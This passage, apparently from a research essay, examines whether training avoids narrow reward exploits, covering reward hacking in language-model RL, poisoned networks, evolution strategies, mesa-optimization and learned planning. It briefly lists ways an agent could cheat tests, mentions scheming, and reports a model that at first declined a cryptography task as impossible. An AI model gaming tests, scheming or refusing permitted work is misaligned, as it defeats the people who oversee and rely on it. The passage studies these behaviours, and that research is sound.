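In the unprotected run, the gradient grew larger as the hacking began. This shows that the reward rose steeply on the way to the exploit, not that the exploit is narrow. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, and a large gradient on the way up pulls training towards the peak. Ackermann and colleagues measured sharpness in weight space in a different experiment, on summarizing forum posts. They added 32 random changes to the weights and recorded the largest drop in reward. In the later part of each training phase, sharpness, the gradient and the reward model's errors all fell.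 Since all three changed during the same runs, this is only moderate evidence that sharpness and error are related. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if a reward has flat but wrong maxima, their penalty could even cause reward hacking.

Kim and Sim found a similar pattern for an image generator. They measured sharpness as the largest drop in reward that a small change to an image could cause. During training, higher sharpness correlated with lower scores from two other models of human preference (−0.80 and −0.67). But they measured sharpness over images rather than over the generator's weights. A wide range of weights could produce the same image, even if small changes to that image would sharply lower its reward, just as half of all weights opened the lock in the earlier example with the label.

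An exploit may also lie in the same connected region as ordinary behaviour. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, walk through such regions in three steps:

1. Find the directions in which the network's outputs are least sensitive to its weights, and take a small step along them.
2. Take a few gradient steps that bring the outputs back to those of the original network.
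3. Continue, and recompute the insensitive directions whenever the outputs start to drift.

The walk can also include a push towards a chosen property. In a small simulated world designed for safety research, the method found a reward-hacking strategy near a trained agent. In another task, it found a different way of navigating that earned a similar reward. These results suggest that exploits aren't always isolated, at least in toy environments. They don't show that ordinary training would follow the same path, or that the reward-hacking region is wide, since a path can also lead into a narrow region.

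Fan and colleagues found that poisoned networks had noticeably smaller basins, even when the mislabelled examples amounted to only about 3% of the original training set. This is only a loose analogy for high-reward exploits because, unlike an exploit, a poisoned network scores no better than other networks on the original objective.

Nobody seems to have measured the basin of an actual exploit in a large language model. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating what share of starting weights leads to a given behaviour after training. This would be even more useful, because it would measure the basin of attraction and so capture slopes as well as width.

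### Averaging the reward over nearby weights

Evolution strategies offer a way to make width count directly. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, write their objective as

J(θ) = average of R(θ + σε)

where R is the reward, ε is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise for every weight, and σ sets the size of the noise. In each round, the method shifts the weights by an amount proportional to the average of R × ε over all the noisy copies, which on average points uphill on J. A peak counts only as much as its neighbourhood does.

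In high dimensions this can flatten even a peak that is much wider than the noise. Suppose the reward is a Gaussian peak of height 1 and its width, measured as a standard deviation, is w in each of n directions. At its centre, the averaged reward is

(1 + σ²/w²)^(−n/2)

If the peak is ten times as wide as the noise (w = 10σ), noise in a single direction lowers it by only half a percent. Noise in 1,000 directions leaves only about 0.7% of its height (1.01^−500 ≈ 0.007), because the small moves add up. A typical noisy copy lies about 32σ from the centre, more than three times the width of the peak.

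If the intended behaviour earns a reward of 1 throughout a very wide region, an exploit with this shape has the higher averaged reward only if its peak is more than about 145 times as high. A high enough reward can still make up for a narrow peak, and the height required falls quickly as the peak widens. A peak 27 times as wide as the noise keeps half of its height after averaging.

The number of directions that matter is just as important. If only 20 of 1,000 directions affect the exploit, a peak ten times as wide as the noise keeps about 90% of its height. The constant shifts that Gröger and colleagues trained suggest that some behaviours might depend on relatively few directions. If a tendency to cheat is one of these behaviours, averaging over nearby weights would do little to suppress it.

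Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with GRPO by training a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. The reward was easy to hack because it depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. When GRPO used little or no penalty for departing from the original model, the trained model sometimes produced nonsense symbols of about the right length. Stronger penalties prevented this. Models trained with evolution strategies never hacked the reward, even without such a penalty.

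The comparison covers one task and one model, with four runs for each setting. Qiu and colleagues also give an explanation for the result that doesn't involve width. GRPO picks tokens at random while it explores, so it can produce a nonsense symbol by chance and then reinforce it, whereas in evolution strategies each noisy copy always chooses its most likely token. They say they still lack direct evidence that evolution strategies work by smoothing a jagged reward. A short correct answer already earns the maximum reward in this task, so the experiment can't show what would happen if an exploit scored far higher than the intended behaviour.

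Hayes and colleagues extended the method to models with up to 32 billion weights and compared how often at least one of several answers to a mathematics problem was correct. Models trained with evolution strategies did better than those trained with reinforcement learning when allowed more than a few answers, because their answers were more varied. The two methods therefore reach different kinds of solution. But greater variety need not mean less cheating, since the answers could still include an occasional exploit.

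### Reward hacking in separate training runs

Hacking recurred in the experiments on language models, whereas we would expect different training runs to miss most exploits if they were isolated points. Ackermann and colleagues trained their smaller learner three times with different random seeds. Without a safeguard, it answered an average of 20.7% of questions correctly, about half the 41.0% it reached with the gradient penalty. The larger learner's true accuracy also collapsed. The model that Qiu and colleagues trained with GRPO found its nonsense symbols on a different task.

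Such exploits are probably easy to reach from ordinary pretrained weights. If each one occupied a tiny, isolated region of parameter space, it is very unlikely that all of these runs would have found one.

But this evidence is indirect. All these learners were Qwen2.5 models trained with versions of GRPO, so they aren't independent samples. Recurrence is also better evidence about the size of the basin of attraction than about the size of the high-reward region itself, since a strong slope could lead every run into a small region. Some agents may also work out an exploit by planning at run time, without having learned it beforehand. And models don't always adopt an exploit that is easy to reach. Qiu and colleagues saw hacking only sometimes, even with a weak penalty or none.

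### Counting exploits

Another argument for breadth is that there are usually many more ways to cheat than to do a task properly. An agent could edit the test file, detect the tests and print the expected results, or stop the tests from running. Even if each exploit occupied a narrow region, together they could occupy more volume than the intended behaviour.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) make the best-known objection to such reasoning. They were replying to the claim that advanced AI systems will probably scheme (behave well in training to gain power later) because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize.

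Suppose a network has learned the correct yes-or-no answers for 500 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs. Only about 1 in 10^85 of the functions that fit those answers gets at least 90% of the other 524 right. If training picked any fitting function with equal probability, good generalization would practically never happen. Networks often do generalize well, so how many functions of a given kind exist is a very poor guide to what training finds.

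The objection works against counting behaviours as if they were all equally likely, but it doesn't refute an argument about the volume of weights that produce them, because a single simple function can take up more volume than a vast number of complicated ones. A thousand elaborate exploits may therefore have negligible total volume. But one simple exploit could take up more volume than the intended behaviour, and "make the tests pass" is arguably a simpler rule than "write the program that the user wanted".

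The comparison with generalization is also limited because the objective itself favours an exploit that earns a higher reward. Functions that fit the same 500 answers, by contrast, all have the same training score, so only the biases of the network and the training method can separate them. If networks tend to learn simple rules that explain their rewards, and a simple rule can take advantage of a mistake in those rewards, the tendency that normally produces good generalization would favour the exploit too.

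## Search carried out by the trained network

A network could find an exploit that isn't stored in its weights by listing candidate plans while it runs, scoring each and returning the best. This procedure is short, so a large region of parameter space might implement it, even though the plan it returns is an extreme point of whatever it scores.

Such a network could be flat, in the sense that a small change to its weights need not make its output much worse. Suppose it scores a million plans and returns the one with the highest score, and a small change to the weights shifts each score by at most δ. The network may now return a different plan, but by the original scores the new plan is at most 2δ worse than the old one, because the old plan's score fell by at most δ and the new plan's rose by at most δ. If the old plan led by more than 2δ, the output doesn't change. This is true however rare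 or extreme the winning plan is, as long as the change to the weights leaves the procedure intact.

### Learned optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this possibility. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most networks are not optimizers either, because training did the searching. But training could also produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is whatever criterion training happened to give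 it.

They expect search to be most useful when a network faces many different situations, and they illustrate this with a toy model. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking the best of a million plans takes about 20 bits. Training supplies P bits in total and has to spread them over N situations that each need a different policy. Teaching the network to do x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) of those bits. Each situation then gets

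(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be 10x². With 20 situations, one bit of search is best, and it raises the total for each situation only from 500 to 500.5. With 400 situations, 20 bits is best, and the total for each situation rises from 25 to 35.

Their second argument, based on compression, is that a training process that favours short descriptions might find a general method for solving mazes even if it only ever sees one maze. The general method takes fewer bits to describe than a list of every turn in a long maze. Its short description is also the main reason to expect a broad basin, since random networks tend to compute simple functions. But a short description guarantees neither a broad basin nor a slope that leads there. Hubinger and colleagues warn that gradient training may fail to reach a network that searches, because much of the algorithm may have to be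 in place before any of it improves the score.

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two kinds of optimization. Direct optimization computes an answer to each new problem as it arises, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of moves. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from problems to answers in advance, which spreads the computation over all later uses. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best answer, while an amortized one only gets closer to the distribution of answers it learned from, so its behaviour should stay near what it has done before.

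Step 4 of the four-step argument is that edge instantiation does not threaten trained networks as it threatens an ideal maximizer. This would be fairly plausible if trained networks were purely amortized, but Millidge thinks advanced AI will probably be a mostly amortized hybrid. The Go program AlphaGo was such a hybrid, in which a learned network suggested moves and a tree search examined them. Millidge also thinks powerful search is hard to implement inside a network because each pass has a fixed length, but that a search could extend over several passes if earlier ones leave information for later ones.

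Commenters on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* disputed parts of this. One replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. Another pointed out that extra computation in reinforcement learning mostly goes toward more exploration. If exploration finds the extreme solutions that a direct optimizer would find, the amortized policy will learn them too.

### Look-ahead and planning in game-playing networks

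Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. The network proposes a move after a single pass through its 15 layers. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not. They then looked for signs of the third move in the winning line, which is the player's second move, made after the opponent's reply.

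In one test, the researchers replaced the network's activations for a single square with activations from a slightly altered position. Doing this in layer 10 to the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The same change to the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares would lower it only to about 37%. In another test, a probe (a small classifier that reads the activations) identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights.

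This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, as search requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

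The evidence is more detailed for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or a planning procedure. They trained probes with only 160 parameters to predict from the agent's activations which way it would later push a box off each square. The decoded plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

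To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the agent's activations to represent the long route. Depending on the layer altered, the agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of cases and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. With random changes of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34% and 4% to 32% of cases, respectively.

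Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in an agent of the same type. The agent stores its plan in 59 of its 96 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers matching the board. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels cut the share by 10.5%. Small groups of weights extend a path by one square at a time. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and delete its last steps, so that another path can take over.

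This agent comes close to the short procedure in the objection. It applies the same few weights at every square, so the method isn't tied to the size of the board. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level once the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. Gradient training can therefore reach a planning algorithm that can produce longer plans than any it made in training. However, the agent looks for a route that works, not the highest-scoring of all possible outcomes, and nobody seems to have measured the basin of a network that searches.

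Finding a good move also doesn't guarantee that the network plays it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the winning move but the final layer gave a different one. Look-ahead worked much as it did in solved puzzles, but 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safer moves. When the researchers shifted the activations away from safer moves, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

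Leela's network is trained to match the results of a tree search. On these puzzles, that search would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move, so the training objective does not explain the failure. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network had learned habits that suit ordinary positions and applied them where they did not fit. This counts in favour of step 4, because habits learned from typical cases can suppress an unusual plan even after the network has found it. But the engine recovered the winning moves when they turned its tree search back on and gave it enough time.

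### Planning in language models

Evidence of silent planning in language models is weaker. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model plans only if its internal representation of a future word makes it write that word and also shapes the words before it. Given their prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an" rather than "a". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest always wrote "a".

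On rhyming couplets, the same models showed only one of the effect's two parts. When the researchers replaced the representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it did not fit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, which found both parts in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model chose "rabbit" as a rhyme before it wrote the line ending in that word, and made the rest of the line fit.

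Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for rhyme planning in three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme from activations at the line break, before the second line began. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the swap produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In every other model it had almost no effect, so those models did not use the information even when it was present. The swaps covered only five pairs of prompts.

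Other studies suggest planning is short-range. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that the internal signal of future tokens weakened drastically with distance in two language models. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, found that activations differed between when a model continued a group of related items, such as sea animals, and when it switched to a new one. This process is search only in the sense of looking through memory, since it doesn't pick the best output by a criterion.

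Written reasoning also has limits. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the move sequences that language models considered in written reasoning about the board game four-in-a-row. The models searched less deeply than people, and the number of alternatives they considered predicted how well they played better than depth did. They wrote out some long lines of play but did not act on them.

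Some apparently systematic abilities may not involve search or any other general method. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that networks can do arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb.

These results don't establish a general limit. Most come from open models much weaker than the best current ones, and Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models. The fixed length of a pass may also be less restrictive than Millidge thought. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead while it searches a graph, which is 3 steps with 4 layers and 129 with 10. The paper proves that gradient-based training can find this design if the training examples show suitable step-by-step reasoning, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models contain it.

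### Search around the network

The search can also run outside the network. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of such systems, divides them into a method for choosing what to explore, an estimate of how good each candidate is, and a rule for how each step changes the situation. The simplest version draws many answers from a model and keeps the one that a checker scores highest. One commenter on Millidge's post described this as direct optimization, which needs no further training of the model, and reinforcement learning on the same scores as its amortized form. The shape of basins limits only reinforcement learning, because sampling and filtering doesn't change the weights.

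If each draw produces a particular output with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For an output with a probability of one in a million, this gives:

| Draws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

Someone who asks the model once will almost certainly not see this output, but a system that samples a million answers and keeps the best will probably return it if it scores highest.

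How much the score improves depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 draws is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a million is 4.9 above, so a thousand times as many draws bring a modest gain. But if one output in a million is an exploit that scores 100 while ordinary answers score about 1, the search returns the exploit once it is drawn.

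Long reasoning and teams of agents can do better than independent draws because each attempt can build on earlier ones. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives an example. HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's language models, found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest keys, the attack reduced the expected work needed to break the scheme from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

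Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack, but they had not settled whether this was possible. Several copies of the model read the literature, exchanged ideas and ran experiments, with occasional nontechnical guidance from a researcher. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to make it work. They then built a program that tested the full attack.

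Nobody knows how likely a single attempt was to find this attack, so we can't include it in the table, but it was evidently rare among the ideas that experts had tried. The model's weights only had to contain the general skills needed to look for the attack, not the attack itself. The search succeeded by using the structure of the problem, as Gaussian elimination does on XORSAT problems.

### Criteria, candidates and checkers

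This objection is limited because a search maximizes the criterion it applies, which may not be the training reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to look for red things, and in a maze with blue doors it would head for the wrong objects. Its plans would score extremely high on the learned criterion but could earn very little reward. Learned search therefore won't necessarily find the exploits in the training reward, but it could find other extremes that nobody anticipated.

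If the candidates come from the network's own distribution, N draws can raise the chance of getting a particular output by a factor of at most N. A network that produces a particular 20-digit code with a probability of 1 in 10^20 has only a 1 in 100 billion chance of producing it in a billion draws. The search therefore still depends on which outputs training made likely. In a second project that Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview looked for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. At first it would not work on the problem and wrote that no improvement was possible. It found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best only after a researcher had repeatedly told it to look for new and difficult ideas.

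There are ways around this limit. If a checker confirms each digit of the code separately, 200 tries are enough. An agent can also easily write a program that tries all million six-digit codes, even if its network would practically never type a given code itself. The program's success doesn't depend on the probability the network gives to any one code.

Finally, the checker can be wrong. Suppose one draw in 1,000 is a real solution and one in 10,000 is a wrong answer that passes the check. About 9% of the answers that pass are then wrong. On a harder problem, where only one draw in 10 million is a real solution, 99.9% of the answers that pass are wrong. More sampling doesn't help, because it produces real solutions and wrong answers that pass in the same proportion.

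The quality of the check varied greatly between the two cryptography projects. The team could run the attack on HAWK and see that it worked. The attack on AES needs far too much data for anyone to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the attack, which the model had found in a week, was correct.

The stopping rule also affects which answer a search returns. A search that stops at the first passing answer returns a typical one, much like the person in Yudkowsky's example who picks at random from everything that counts as a smile. Keeping the highest-scoring of a million answers is much more likely to return an extreme case, which may be the best answer or the one whose score most exceeds its quality.

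### What survives of the four-step argument

Learned search does not contradict premise 2, that gradient training favours wide regions of parameter space, since a network that searches could itself occupy a wide region. Support for the premise still depends on the earlier evidence.

Premise 1, that extreme solutions are rare and narrow, remains plausible for a network that must store an arbitrary solution in its weights, but it doesn't apply to a network that can search for the solution instead.

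Step 3, that training does not find extreme solutions, is also weaker when a network is trained on the results of a search. Leela's network is trained on the results of a tree search, and Sandmann and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on checkable problems trains language models on their own successful chains of reasoning. If a search finds an exploit, training can then make the network more likely to use it, even if no slope in the reward led there from the network's earlier behaviour.

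Step 4 does not follow for systems that search. Training could miss every narrow optimum in parameter space and still produce a network that searches for extreme plans, or one that someone uses as part of a larger search. The step is still somewhat plausible for a network that answers in one pass with little internal search, because its outputs tend to stay close to those that training made likely.
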